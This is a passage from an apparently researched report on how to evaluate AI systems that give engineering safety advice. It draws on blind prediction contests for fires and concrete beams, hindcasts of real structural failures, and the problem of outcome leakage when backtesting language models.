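On the harder test, a weighted pool of seven models of mixed quality got 87.8% of answers right, compared with 83.8% for a pool with equal weights. The best single model got 88.0%, so weighting mainly kept the weaker models from lowering the pool's accuracy. But the weighted pool was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best single model. If this reduction in confident errors also holds for engineering questions, it may matter more for safety advice than a small gain in accuracy.

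*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared human experts' estimates of the risk of ransomware attacks with those of language models playing the parts of several experts. The models' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but the models expressed uncertainty less consistently. The human estimates were not known to be right, so the comparison shows only that the models could imitate a panel of experts. A workshop report, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), lists calibration against ground truth as a key unsolved problem for simulated experts.

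AI systems don't get tired, so an analyst could test one on far more questions than a human panel would sit through. The analyst could ask for 1% values on 300 independent questions, where about three true answers should fall below the system's values. If 15 did, the system's "1%" would really mean about 5%, and any failure probability that relied on it could be several times too low or too high. Writing that many questions would be hard, though. Brown and Aspinall had trouble finding even 11 that covered the subject and that most of their experts couldn't already answer.

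## Blind predictions of physical tests

Laboratories can keep producing new questions through blind prediction contests. The organisers publish the design of a beam or the plan of a furnished room, collect predictions until a deadline, and then break the beam or set fire to the room. The results are known within days, and no entrant can have looked them up beforehand.

A standard from the American body ASTM distinguishes three ways to test a fire model. In a blind simulation, modellers get only a description of the starting conditions and work out their own inputs. In an open simulation, they also get the results of the experiment. In a specified simulation, everyone runs the same input file, which tests the program but not its user. Rein, Torero and colleagues (2009), in *Round-Robin Study of a priori Modelling Predictions of The Dalmarnock Fire Test*, noted that most comparisons of fire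 models with experiments are open, including a large one for nuclear plants, and that the few blind ones involved very simple fires. They therefore organised a blind comparison using a more complex fire.

### The Dalmarnock fire

In July 2006, researchers burned a furnished flat in a 23-storey concrete building in Glasgow. The living room measured 3.5 by 4.75 metres and held a two-seat sofa, two desks with computers, full bookcases, coffee tables and lamps. The fire started beside the sofa, in a plastic wastepaper basket containing crumpled newspaper and about half a litre of heptane, a flammable liquid. A blanket hung over the arm of the sofa, directly above the basket. The first bookcase caught fire after about four and a half minutes. At five minutes the room reached flashover, when almost everything exposed in a room ignites at once. Anyone inside has to get out before then.

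Seven teams submitted ten simulations. Eight of the simulations used the Fire Dynamics Simulator, a program that divides a room into small cells and calculates how hot gas flows between them. The other two used a simpler program that treats each room as a hot layer above a cool one. The teams received the room's dimensions, 50 photographs, a description of each piece of furniture, and the heat output of a replica sofa that the organisers had burned in a laboratory. They also learned that someone had broken a window from outside after 800 seconds, and they saw press reports and a five-minute video. The exercise was therefore only partly blind, though the teams did not have the measurements from the test. Rein and colleagues asked for best estimates, without safety factors.

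| Simulation | Basis for the sofa fire | Flashover (seconds) | Highest average smoke temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Another sofa experiment | 850 | 790 |
| A2 | Another sofa experiment | 290 | 500 |
| B | Replica sofa | 840 | 690 |
| C | Replica sofa | Never | 200 |
| D1 | Standard growth formula | 200 | 720 |
| D2 | The program's own prediction | 80 | 1,150 |
| E1 | The program's own prediction | 180 | 900 |
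| E2 | Standard growth formula | 180 | 610 |
| F1 | Replica sofa | 720 | 590 |
| F2 | Replica sofa | 850 | 720 |
| Actual fire | | 300 | 750 |

Rein and colleagues judged one simulation good, four acceptable in some sense and five poor. The late predictions are the dangerous ones because they overestimate the time people have to escape. An escape plan that relied on simulation B would have overestimated it by nine minutes.

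Natural variation between fires doesn't explain this spread. The researchers also burned an identical flat two floors below, with less heptane and very different ventilation, and its time to flashover was within ten seconds of the other flat's. Since most teams used the same program, their predictions differed mainly because they chose different inputs. An AI agent that runs such a program has to choose those inputs too.

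One of the inputs was misleading because the replica sofa had burned without a blanket. When the researchers later repeated the experiment with a blanket, the fire grew about three times as fast. The four simulations that started from the replica's measured heat output predicted flashover after 12 to 14 minutes or not at all.

The table also shows why one correct number is weak evidence. Simulation A2 predicted the time of flashover to within ten seconds, but its highest smoke temperature was a third too low. Simulation E1 predicted the fire's total heat output to within about 10%, but overestimated some local temperatures during the fire's growth by up to 200%.

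### Fitting a known result

In *Modelling of the Growth Phase of Dalmarnock Fire Test One*, Rein, Jahn and Torero modelled the first minutes of the fire again with the same program, after the measurements were available. They ran many simulations and adjusted the uncertain inputs until the agreement with the measurements was acceptable. The blind simulations had overstated the temperature of the hot smoke layer in this phase by 20% to 500%, while the new ones were out by 10% to 50%. The error for temperatures at single points fell from 20–800% to 20–200%.

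The modellers now knew the results the program had to match, so this improvement doesn't show that it had become better at predicting fires. In one comparison, simulations with cells of 15 and 20 cm matched the measurements better than those with cells of 5 and 10 cm, even though smaller cells should normally bring the program closer to the exact solution of its equations. The errors from the coarse cells probably happened to cancel other errors, and in a different room they might add up instead.

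Most published checks of engineering models have this weakness. Van and Barends, in *General Report of Technical Session 3B*, reviewed papers that compared calculations with measurements of tunnels, excavations and foundations. Almost all the calculations were made after the event, and the engineers were satisfied with results within 10% to 50% of the measurements. A developer's demonstration that an AI system can reproduce a well-known fire or collapse is even weaker evidence, because the system may have been trained on the investigation report.

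### Deep beams and bridge girders

Structural engineers have run many blind prediction contests on concrete. One of the best documented took place at the University of Toronto in 2015. The specimen was a strip of concrete 4 metres deep and 25 cm wide, with 19 metres between supports. It represented a slice of a very thick slab, such as the foundation of a tall building. Part of it had no stirrups, the vertical steel bars that hold a beam together when a diagonal crack opens. Failure along such a crack, called shear failure, can come with little warning.

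The strip failed under a load of 685 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of 70 tonnes. The 66 predictions ranged from 250 to 3,773 kN. *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs* (Collins, Quach and Bentz, 2020) reports that half of them were between 1.5 and 5.5 times the actual failure load. The American design code of 2014 gave 2,615 kN, almost four times the failure load, while the Canadian code gave 675 kN.

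The gap between the codes arises because cracks open wider in a deep slab than in a shallow one, so their rough faces grip each other less and the slab fails at a lower stress. The American rule dated from the early 1960s and was based on specimens with an average depth of only 34 cm, where this effect hardly matters.

In 2021 the University of California, Berkeley, tested a similar beam, 3.56 metres deep, and received 59 entries. The winner's prediction was 2.7% too high for the half without stirrups and 9.8% too low for the half with them.

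Delft University of Technology has organised such contests since 2014. It picks types of construction that are common in practice but rare in published tests, and has used the results to improve Dutch guidelines for computer analysis. For its 2023 contest it built two full-scale copies of a girder system that Dutch bridges have used since the 1950s. Under current rules many of these bridges are too weak in shear, though they carry today's traffic without reported incidents. Ibrahim, Poliotti and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental results of Delft blind prediction contest on shear behaviour*, found that the girders failed at total loads of 1,517 and 3,171 kN, and that all three codes they checked underestimated the shear strength by a wide margin. Such underestimates would lead owners to strengthen or close bridges unnecessarily, whereas the American code had overestimated strength at Toronto,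 which is dangerous.

The first Delft girder also showed that the right answer can be unclear even after a test. At 1,517 kN the top layer of concrete came loose from the girder and the load dropped. The load then rose to 1,850 kN, when the concrete under the jack crushed. Ibrahim and colleagues count only the first peak, because the second depended on the jack clamping the layers together, which is unlikely on a real bridge. TU Delft scored the entries both ways, and the top three got the same points each time. The choice of peak could have changed the result, so a contest should define failure before the test.

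Tests of heated structures add another source of error, since an engineer has to predict how hot the steel gets as well as how it then behaves. Lange and Boström separated the two in *A Priori Round Robin Study of the Calculated Response*. Several groups predicted how two identical loaded steel beams, each 5.4 metres long, would respond in a furnace in Sweden. The groups then received the measured steel temperatures and refined their models. Any error that disappears at this second stage came from a group's predicted temperatures, and any that remains comes from its model of the beam. An evaluator could use the same two stages to locate an AI system's errors.

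### Whether a contest with one specimen is a lottery

In *What We Can and Cannot Learn from a Single Shear Test* (Xu, Dönmez and colleagues, 2023), Zdeněk Bažant, a leading researcher on the fracture of concrete, and his co-authors reject contests like the one at Berkeley as "in essence, a lottery". The entrants knew the concrete's stiffness and the compressive strength it had to reach, but not its tensile strength, the energy needed to open a crack in it, or how far it would slowly deform under load. The three unknown properties vary widely between concretes of the same compressive strength.

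To show how much this matters, Xu and colleagues ran their own computer model of the Berkeley beam with three sets of properties, all realistic and all matching the compressive strength. The predicted failure loads for the half without stirrups were 511, 673 and 884 kN, which are 3%, 36% and 79% too high. Nobody had grounds to prefer one set until the test result was known.

Xu and colleagues then used records of earlier beam tests to estimate the chance that a prediction from such limited information would come within 2.7% of the true load. Their estimates range from 0.14% to 8.46%. They consider 0.90% the most realistic and conclude that the winner was lucky.

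That probability is for a single guess, but the Berkeley contest had 59 entrants. If each independently had a 0.90% chance of coming that close, at least one would do so in about 41% of contests. A very close winning prediction is therefore unremarkable, and we can learn little from it about the winner's method.

The most skilful entrant would also rarely win. Suppose that 58 engineers are equally good and one is better, with errors typically half as large, and that nobody tends to predict too high or too low. The better engineer is twice as likely as any other to predict very close to the true value, and so has about a 2 in 60 chance of winning, or 1 in 30. With 20 different specimens and a prize for the lowest average error, the better engineer would win most of the time.

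NC State University's *NC State Ph.D. Students Win Blind Prediction Contest* (2021) describes a contest on one concrete column that drew 116 entries. Students won with hand calculations, and the article presents their win as confirmation that simple calculations do a good job. That may well be true, but a result from one column can't confirm it.

A single test can expose a dangerously wrong design method, although it can't show that a rule is safe or identify the best forecaster. Xu and colleagues are less convincing when they say that a single test provides no evidence about whether a design code is correct. They estimate that the shear strength of comparable beams varies by roughly 20% to 30% around its average, which is too little to explain why the Toronto slab failed at about a quarter of the load the American code gave. The result also fitted a series of 17 earlier tests at Toronto,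 and the 2019 edition of the American code added a correction for depth.

They also write that simple analysis of cross-sections, without fracture mechanics, won both contests. But Toronto's overall winners, Cervenka, Cervenka and colleagues, used a detailed computer model based on fracture mechanics, as they explain in *Prediction of Shear Failure of Large Beam Based on Fracture Mechanics*. They predicted 745 kN, which was 9% too high. When they later changed only the type and size of the elements into which the model divides the beam, its predictions ranged from 603 to 906 kN, which is better evidence for the lottery argument.

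Xu and colleagues propose measuring the missing properties and giving them to the entrants, which costs very little compared with a large beam test. For a 2018 contest on steel columns, the Applied Technology Council, an American engineering organisation, supplied the results of material tests and the measured response of one specimen. But better data alone do not ensure accurate predictions. In *Blind competition on the numerical simulation of steel-fiber-reinforced concrete beams* (2021), entrants had test data to calibrate their models, yet their errors still reached 40% for the failure load, 113% for the deflection and 600% for the strain. Users of the same commercial program got very different results.

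### Ranges that should hold the answer

Entrants should also say how far off their best guess might be, because a single guess can be right by luck. Hynes and Vanmarcke asked for this in a 1976 study, which Winkler, Hora and Baca (1992) describe in *The Quality of Experts' Probabilities Obtained Through Formal Elicitation Techniques*. Engineers were building a highway embankment across tidal marshes north of Boston. Seven experts received geological data, drilling results and measurements taken during the filling so far, and used their own models to predict how much more fill the clay underneath could carry before the embankment failed.

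It failed after another 18.7 feet (5.7 metres). Each expert had given one range that should contain the answer half the time and a wider one that should contain it 95% of the time. None of the seven narrower ranges contained the answer, and only three of the seven wider ones did.

If the experts had been well calibrated and their errors independent, the chance of seven misses with the narrower ranges would have been 1 in 128. But all seven were predicting the behaviour of the same clay, so one unexpected ground condition could have made them all miss. Because of this weakness, which the Berkeley contest shares, the study can't show on its own that such experts are generally overconfident. Winkler and colleagues also cite a study of space systems by Roger Cooke, in which 35 of 80 ranges missed the true value, when only about eight should have.

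With enough specimens, an evaluator can check whether an entrant's ranges are well calibrated. Suppose an entrant gives 90% ranges for 20 specimens made from different batches of concrete. A well-calibrated entrant would miss about two, and would miss five or more only about 4% of the time. An entrant whose ranges contain the test result only 60% of the time would miss five or more about 95% of the time. Twenty beams as large as Toronto's would be very expensive, but most of the 20 could be small. The organisers should include some large ones, since the Toronto contest exposed an error that grows with depth.

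An honest range of predictions can be wide. Cervenka and colleagues submitted a failure load of 745 kN for the Toronto strip, but when they let the concrete's properties vary at random along it, 32 simulations gave loads from 544 to 907 kN. An owner deciding whether a slab is safe needs to know the lowest of these loads more than the submitted one.

### How an AI system should enter

No AI system appears to have entered a published contest on a structure or a building fire. The nearest work is on other subjects. *SciPredict* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) is about fundraising, but its design would suit engineering. Language models, lay people and experts ranked the same 30 projects over 72 hours while the projects were still raising money, and the researchers deposited the predictions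 in a public archive before anyone knew the results. The models compared every pair of projects in both orders, in case the order affected the answer.

An AI entry in a structural or fire contest could follow these rules:

1. The developer freezes the system before the organisers publish the specimen. This covers the model version, the instructions and any software the system can run. A model name is not enough, as the impossible mechanics problems showed when one model's results changed sharply within a day or two under the same name.
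2. The organisers use only tests whose results nobody has published. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) found no sign that models recited values from widely used chemistry datasets, but they did repeat values from sources such as Wikipedia word for word. A finished test will do if its results are still secret, and the system should have no access to news about it.
3. For each specimen, the system gives 5%, 50% and 95% values for the failure load, or for the time to flashover, and a probability for each way the specimen might fail. The organisers define failure in advance.
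4. The system answers many times, say 20, and the developer deposits every answer. A rule fixed beforehand, such as taking the median of each value, turns them into a single entry. A developer who could submit 20 entries and advertise the best one would be buying 20 lottery tickets.
5. Engineers get the same information, the same time and the same software. A second group of engineers should work with the AI system's help, because that is how most firms would use it.
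6. After the first deadline, everyone receives the measured inputs, such as steel temperatures or concrete properties, and predicts again before seeing how the specimen behaved.
7. Everyone also says whether the specimen will carry a stated load, so that the organisers can count misses and false alarms.

The last rule brings the contest closer to real advice. If the Toronto organisers had asked whether the strip would carry 1,000 kN, half the entrants' predictions would have committed them to saying yes, and each of those answers would have been a miss. An engineer would apply safety factors before approving a load, so the organisers should also ask what load each entrant would allow.

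### From new specimens to old structures

Even a very good result in such a contest would come from specimens that are easier to assess than an old bridge, because the laboratory has just built them and entrants know the dimensions and the position of every steel bar. An engineer who relies on an inspection file may have the wrong asphalt thickness, as at Fern Hollow. At Dalmarnock, the teams had far more information than a fire modeller usually gets, and half of their simulations still did poorly.

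Entrants can also tell from the specimen where to look for failure. The Delft researchers added steel to the parts of the girders that they didn't want to fail, and the Toronto strip had one deliberately weaker side. On a real bridge, finding the weak part is often the hardest step, and a system that predicts shear strength well may never examine the rusted plate where the bridge would fail.

Age is even harder to reproduce. The main girders in the Delft tests were less than a year old. They had the outdated steel layout of older bridges but had not been exposed to decades of traffic, salt and corrosion. Loading in a laboratory lasts hours or days and can be stopped before anyone gets hurt, whereas a bridge carries its own weight all its life and may fail under a load it has carried many times before. Winkler and colleagues, writing about nuclear waste, point out that applying the results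 of a simple laboratory experiment to a complicated real site may itself require expert judgement.

Contests could narrow the gap by using old material. When an owner demolishes a bridge, a laboratory could save some of the beams and give entrants the original drawings and inspection reports, including any errors. It would then load the beams until they break. This would test together how well entrants read files, judge corrosion and calculate strength. The beams would still not be a fair sample of those in old bridges, because owners choose which bridges to demolish, and a beam too weak to survive removal would never reach the laboratory.

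## Reconstructing past failures

A structure that people relied on until it failed is a more realistic test case than a laboratory specimen. An evaluator can choose a date before the failure, give an AI system only the information people had then, ask for its advice, and compare the answer with what investigators later found. A prediction made this way is called a hindcast. The evaluator doesn't have to wait for the outcome, and the records contain the gaps and mistakes of real practice.

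A test based on the Fern Hollow Bridge might give the system everything in the owner's file up to 1 October 2021, about four months before the collapse. The file would include the inspection photographs and the 2014 load rating, which used the wrong asphalt thickness. The question should be one the owner might have asked, such as whether the 26-ton limit was still acceptable. Asking which part of the bridge was about to fail would give away the outcome. The evaluator then records separately whether the system recommended closure, found the errors in the load rating and noticed the rusted tie plate where the collapse began. Closing the bridge for the wrong reason would still have kept traffic off it, but would be weaker evidence that the system can assess other bridges.

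An evaluator who knows the cause can also spoil the test by choosing what goes in the file, such as the one photograph that shows the tie plate. Including everything dated before the cut-off is safer. In the later modelling of the Dalmarnock fire, the modellers adjusted their inputs until the results fitted the measurements, so it was not a hindcast in this sense.

### Failures with a disputed cause

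Marking a hindcast requires knowing why the structure failed, and investigators may never be sure. In June 2013 a levee about 3.5 metres high gave way near Breitenhagen in Germany, during a flood that lasted more than a month. Calculations based on the best estimates of its soil and water pressures showed it as stable. Kool, Kanning and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian hindcasting method of levee failures*, compared four scenarios:

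- Conditions were as the normal site investigation suggested.
- The levee was more thoroughly soaked than expected.
- A layer loosened by tree roots carried water into the levee.
- A pond on the river side connected the river to the sand and gravel under the levee and raised the water pressure there.

They had no firm reason to prefer any of these, so they gave each a prior probability of 0.25. They combined each scenario with three ways of calculating the stability of a slope and two descriptions of how soil responds to load, which made 24 models, and calculated the probability of failure in each. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of a scenario S, given that the levee failed (F):

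P(S | F) = P(F | S) × P(S) / Σ P(F | Sᵢ) × P(Sᵢ).

When all scenarios start with equal probability, each one's final probability is proportional to how likely the failure was under that scenario. The pond scenario's probability rose from 0.25 to 0.72. It fell to 0.64 when Kool and colleagues counted only failures along a surface like the one they had reconstructed from images of the slide.

That still leaves 36% for the other three scenarios, and the result depends on the priors. An engineer who had given the pond scenario a prior of only 10%, and the others 30% each, would get about 37% for it from the same calculations. Many of the soil strengths came from general tables for similar soils. A German engineering report from 2013 had attributed the failure mainly to the tree roots. Kool and colleagues accept that this is possible, and that the true cause may not be among their scenarios.

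The levee study called its method hindcasting, but it used evidence from the breach itself to explain a known failure. A hindcast of AI advice would use only records available before the flood. If the system had warned about the tree roots, an evaluator using the 2013 report would mark the warning correct, while one using the later study would probably mark it wrong. Advice to investigate that stretch of levee before the next flood would have been right under either explanation.

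Investigators also disagree about why a dam holding mining waste at Brumadinho in Brazil collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing 270 people. According to *The slip surface mechanism of delayed failure of the Brumadinho tailings dam* (Zhu, Zhang and Puzrin, 2024), a panel appointed by the owner, Vale, blamed slow internal deformation (creep) combined with heavy rain, which weakened the waste near the surface. A team from CIMNE, a Spanish research centre for numerical methods, working for Brazilian prosecutors, concluded that drilling a well was a potential trigger. Zhu and colleagues calculated that creep alone could have brought the dam down. According to *Numerical assessment of drilling-induced static liquefaction triggering of Feijão Dam I*, other research has found both the panel's trigger and the drilling plausible.

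If an AI system had advised Vale in 2018 to stop drilling, whether that advice was vital or useless would depend on which account of the trigger is correct. The mudflow destroyed a canteen where miners were having lunch. Advice to move the canteen out of the mudflow's path would have been right whatever the trigger, so evaluators should grade a recommendation separately from the explanation given for it.

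### Warning signs found after a collapse

An evaluator also needs to know which warning signs existed before the failure, and investigators can disagree about that too. The Morandi Bridge in Genoa collapsed on 14 August 2018 and killed 43 people. Radar satellites had been passing over it for years. Analysts can compare the echoes from successive passes to measure movements of a few millimetres at points that reflect radar steadily.

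Milillo, Giardina and colleagues (2019) reported in *Pre-Collapse Space Geodetic Observations of Critical Infrastructure* that a few points near the stay cables of the section that fell had moved faster since 12 March 2017. One sped up from about 10 to 70 millimetres a year, with a stated error of ±2.8. They also found that this section's deck had deformed more than the decks of the two neighbouring sections since 2015.

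In *Comment on "Pre-Collapse Space Geodetic Observations of Critical Infrastructure"*, Lanari, Reale and colleagues (2020) reprocessed the high-resolution radar images with two other methods. They got denser measurements but found only seasonal movement, within a range of about three centimetres, and called the earlier result a false alarm. They dismissed one point in their own results that moved by more than 1.5 centimetres a year because its neighbours had stayed still.

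In *Reply to Lanari, R., et al.* (2020), Milillo and colleagues argued that standard methods can't detect such movements because they measure the deck against a fixed point on the ground, and wind and traffic move a suspended deck so much that only noise remains. Milillo and colleagues had used reference points on the bridge itself to cancel most of that motion. They acknowledged that other Italian teams had used the same software in the standard way and had not found the signal.

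The reply shows why the standard methods might have missed a real movement. But the case for a warning sign still depends on a handful of points and an unusual analysis, which the researchers ran knowing which section had fallen. Running the same analysis with fixed settings on a few hundred standing bridges would show how often it finds such accelerations where nothing is wrong. Until then, an evaluator can't fairly mark an AI system down for finding no warning in the Morandi data.

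The case that a warning was possible is stronger at Brumadinho. Ground instruments had shown no significant movement, and earlier satellite studies had found what looked like ordinary settling. *Advanced analysis of satellite data reveals ground deformation precursors* (Grebby, Sowter and colleagues, 2021) used a radar method that works better over vegetation. In two independent sets of images, it found places where the dam or the waste behind it began to move faster in the last three months before the collapse.

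Grebby and colleagues then tested whether the date of the collapse could have been forecast. Many slopes speed up before they collapse, and their inverse speed (one divided by speed) falls towards zero along a roughly straight line. The forecast collapse date is when that line reaches zero. If a point moves 1 millimetre a day now and 2 millimetres a day in ten days' time, its inverse speed drops from 1 to 0.5, and the line reaches zero after another ten days. They applied this method to four places on the dam. The dam collapsed on day 524 of the record, and all four forecast ranges included that day. The narrowest ran from day 515 to day 527 and the widest from day 523 to day 551.

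The researchers calculated these ranges using images up to the last days before the collapse, and chose the run of measurements that best fitted a straight line. They also repeated the forecasts with only the images available at earlier dates. For one place, the ranges were consistently correct from 51 days before the collapse. For another, the range was first correct 44 days before, wrong when the next image was added, and correct again from 20 days before. A third place showed no acceleration until three days before. Grebby and colleagues suggest that three overlapping ranges would have justified an alarm 44 days before the collapse.

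The University of Nottingham's *Brazilian dam collapse could have been predicted* went further, saying routine monitoring could have predicted the date to within a week, around 40 days ahead. The study supports an early alarm better than it supports such a precise date. Even the alarm rule lacks a proper test for false alarms, because the study compared the dam with only one other, which was still standing and showed steady settling. By the exact version of the rule of three, one dam without a false alarm is compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 95%.

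### Language models and famous collapses

Researchers have hardly begun to test language models on past failures. *Architectural Flaw Detection in Civil Engineering Using GPT-4* (Kumar, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2024) lists seven recent disasters, including the Morandi and Fern Hollow collapses, as reasons to look for flaws early, but its experiment tested whether GPT-4 Turbo could spot missing doors, windows or walls in 100 floor plans. About 65% of the model's flags were correct, and it found 57% of the flawed plans but only 17% of those with missing doors. The model is long out of date, and even a perfect score on this task would have shown little about whether it could foresee a collapse.

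No published study appears to have given a language model a real structure's records from before it failed and scored the model's advice. The most useful recent work comes from general forecasting, where researchers often "backtest" models by asking them about past events as if the outcome were still unknown.

Such tests are very open to leakage. News stories and investigation reports about famous collapses are in the training data, so a model might recommend closing the Fern Hollow Bridge because it has learned that the bridge fell. It doesn't need to remember the report word for word. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe partial memory with a simple formula. If an honest forecast would be h, and the outcome y is 1 for a collapse and 0 otherwise, leakage changes the forecast to

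(1 − w)h + wy,

where w runs from 0 for no leakage to 1 for complete recall. The error shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, and the squared error by (1 − w)².

Suppose a model without leakage would have given a bridge a 10% chance of collapse, and the bridge fell. With w at 0.5, the forecast rises to 55% and its squared error drops from 0.81 to about 0.20, which is three-quarters of the improvement from full recall. With w at only 0.3, the model still gets 51% of that improvement. Under this formula, leakage distorts scores most where the outcome was surprising and the training data covered it well, as with famous collapses.

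Search tools can also reveal what happened later. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 forecasting questions with known outcomes and restricted Google to pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page still contained major information from after that date, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Some old pages had been updated or had sidebar links to recent news, and others showed the wrong date. A page could also reveal the answer by omission, as when a history that ran to 2025 mentioned no war between the United States and Iran.

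El Lahib and colleagues then had an AI model forecast the answers to 93 of these questions, all from 2025 and all with at least one page that revealed the answer. They scored the forecasts by average squared error. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked heavily, so nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from leakage. The same model had classified which pages leaked, though its classifications mostly matched those of human reviewers.

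*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the choice of cases can also reveal the outcome, because whoever writes the questions knows what happened later. If a test asks about an obscure bridge in Pittsburgh, a system may reasonably guess that the bridge became famous because it collapsed. Search rankings can also reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, they got an article on how the Electoral College works, which fits that query only because of what happened on 6 January 2021.

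### How well the remedies work

The easiest remedy is to tell a model to pretend it is still 2021, but Zhang and Stadie cite research in which such instructions failed to suppress recall. Four other remedies are more promising, though no published study has tested them on structural failures.

**Failures after the training cutoff.** A model can't have learned about a collapse that happened after its training data ended. But an investigation as long as the one at Fern Hollow can finish after the model has been retired, and newer models may have been trained on the report. Evaluators could avoid this by obtaining the structure's file soon after a collapse, running current models on it without internet access, depositing the answers, and marking them when the investigators publish. Inspection reports from before the collapse would not count as leakage if they were in the training data, because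 an engineer could have read them too.

Zhang and Stadie showed that evaluators can't reliably detect leakage by comparing scores on failures before and after the cutoff. They gave five leading models only questions that were settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, probably because models know more about the period close to their cutoff.

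Zhang and Stadie propose two better checks. The first is to look for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, since the error of a model that hasn't seen the outcomes should rise gradually. The second is to compare the model with an older one whose training ended before any of the events. Suppose the new model's average squared error is 0.10 lower on failures before its cutoff than on later ones, and the older model's is 0.04 lower on the same cases. The remaining 0.06 is an estimate of leakage, provided that the earlier cases would otherwise have been easier for both models by the same amount.

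These methods detected leakage in models that Zhang and Stadie had deliberately trained on leaked answers, and found none in a matching model trained without them. Among leading models, they showed a clear sign of leakage in one and no significant leakage in five others that would have looked suspicious under the simple comparison. However, the methods need many cases. With perhaps a dozen well-investigated collapses on each side of a cutoff, an evaluator would probably miss all but a very large jump.

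Owners, insurers and engineering firms hold unpublished records of many failures that never reached the news. An evaluator can use each file only a few times, because a developer who has seen it might train on it. The most embarrassing failures may also be missing, because the files come from owners who are willing to share them.

Evaluators can disguise a past failure by changing the structure's name and location, but this helps only if the model doesn't recognise the case from the remaining details. They can ask the model afterwards which structure it was and discard the case if it answers correctly. A wrong answer doesn't rule out a faint memory of the case. By Zhang and Stadie's formula, even a faint memory can improve the score considerably.

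Changing the facts so that the right advice also changes is more revealing. One version of the Fern Hollow file would keep the rusted legs and the wrong load rating. Another would describe sound legs, intact cross-bracing and asphalt as thin as the engineers had assumed. Engineers would recalculate the safe load for both. A system that recommends closing both bridges has either recognised the case or recommends closure too readily, and its answers on unrelated sound bridges would help to show which.

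**Closed search.** The evaluator can turn off the AI's search tools, or limit them to pages saved before the failure, while also using one of the other remedies. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved pages but did not test this. If a live search engine still ranks the saved pages, later events can affect the ranking.

### Why the test needs sound structures

If every file in a test comes from a collapsed structure, a system that labels every structure dangerous gets a perfect score. Evaluators therefore have to include structures that stayed up and account for how much more common they are in practice.

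Suppose 1 bridge in 10,000 falls each year, and a system flags 90% of the bridges that fall and 5% of those that don't. Among a million bridges, 100 fall, and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags about 50,000 bridges that don't fall, so only about 1 in 560 flagged bridges falls that year. In a test with ten fallen and ten sound bridges, the same system would most likely flag nine of the fallen bridges and none of the sound ones, so every bridge it flagged would be one that fell.

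The flags are still useful, because a flagged bridge is 18 times as likely to collapse as the average one. A flag may justify an extra inspection, but it hardly justifies closing the bridge. Across all American bridges, the system would flag about 31,000 sound ones, roughly six times as many as owners replace in a year. Its false alarm rate would have to drop from 1 in 20 to about 1 in 11,000 for half of its flags to be right.

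Ten collapses are also too few to measure precisely how often a system misses one. A system that catches 9 of the 10 might catch anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100% in the long run.

The sound bridges should be similar in type and age to the fallen ones, and their files should look similar. If each collapse has thousands of scanned pages and each sound bridge has only a short inspection report, a system could tell them apart by the length of the file. Some of the sound bridges should also be rusty, or the test will show only that the system can distinguish a badly deteriorated bridge from one in good condition. But if the evaluator picks mostly rusty ones, the false alarm rate measured on them won't apply to bridges in general.

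Some bridges in the sound group may be defective, as the Fern Hollow Bridge was before it fell. If the system flags a standing bridge, engineers should check for a real defect before counting the flag as a false alarm.

### Judges who know the outcome

People who know an outcome tend to think they could have predicted it. This hindsight bias affects anyone who evaluates advice about a structure that has since collapsed. A patch of rust that looked like dozens of others before the collapse looks like an obvious warning afterwards. Claims Journal's *Vale Report Blames Water Level for Brazil Mining Waste Dam Disaster* (2019) shows how far opinions can differ after a failure. Critics said Vale had ignored ample warning signs, while the expert panel found "no apparent signs of distress prior to failure".

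To limit hindsight bias, judges can assess the advice before they learn which structures collapsed. They would see the same file as the AI system, with collapsed and sound structures mixed together, and decide whether the advice was reasonable at the time. A second group could then use the investigation report to check whether the advice would have prevented the failure. Both results matter because reasonable advice can still miss a defect that causes collapse.

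An evaluator can also measure hindsight bias by telling only half the judges the outcome. If 80% of those told say that a competent engineer would have closed the bridge, and only 30% of the others agree, knowing about the collapse has changed the standard they apply. It also helps to give practising engineers the same file and ask what they would advise, because this shows what competent people would have done with that information. They must not recognise the bridge either, which is hard to ensure when the collapse is famous. An AI grader has the same problem, since its training data may describe the collapse.

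## Scoring forecasts before the outcome is known

Forecasts of future events avoid both leakage and hindsight bias, because nobody knows the outcome when the system answers. But to score them against the outcome, an evaluator has to wait for it. The evaluator can shorten the wait by asking for forecasts that come due within months, and some methods score a forecast without using the outcome.

### Turning advice into forecasts

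Nobody can mark the advice "this beam may stay in service for five more years" next summer. But the advice rests on beliefs about what will happen sooner, and the evaluator can ask the system to state them as forecasts:

- There is a 10% chance that the crack at the third weld will exceed 2 mm by next June.
- There is a 25% chance that the lower flange will be thinner than 9 mm at the marked point at the next inspection.
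- There is a 5% chance that a new load rating will lower the weight limit before the end of next year.

Each forecast needs a date, a threshold and an agreed way of measuring. Vague wording can make a forecast impossible to judge, and Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that the problem is often worse for long-range forecasts. The evaluator should also decide beforehand what happens to the forecast if the owner repairs the weld before June. Cancelling the forecast is simplest, but owners tend to repair the worst welds first, so the remaining forecasts will cover the better ones.

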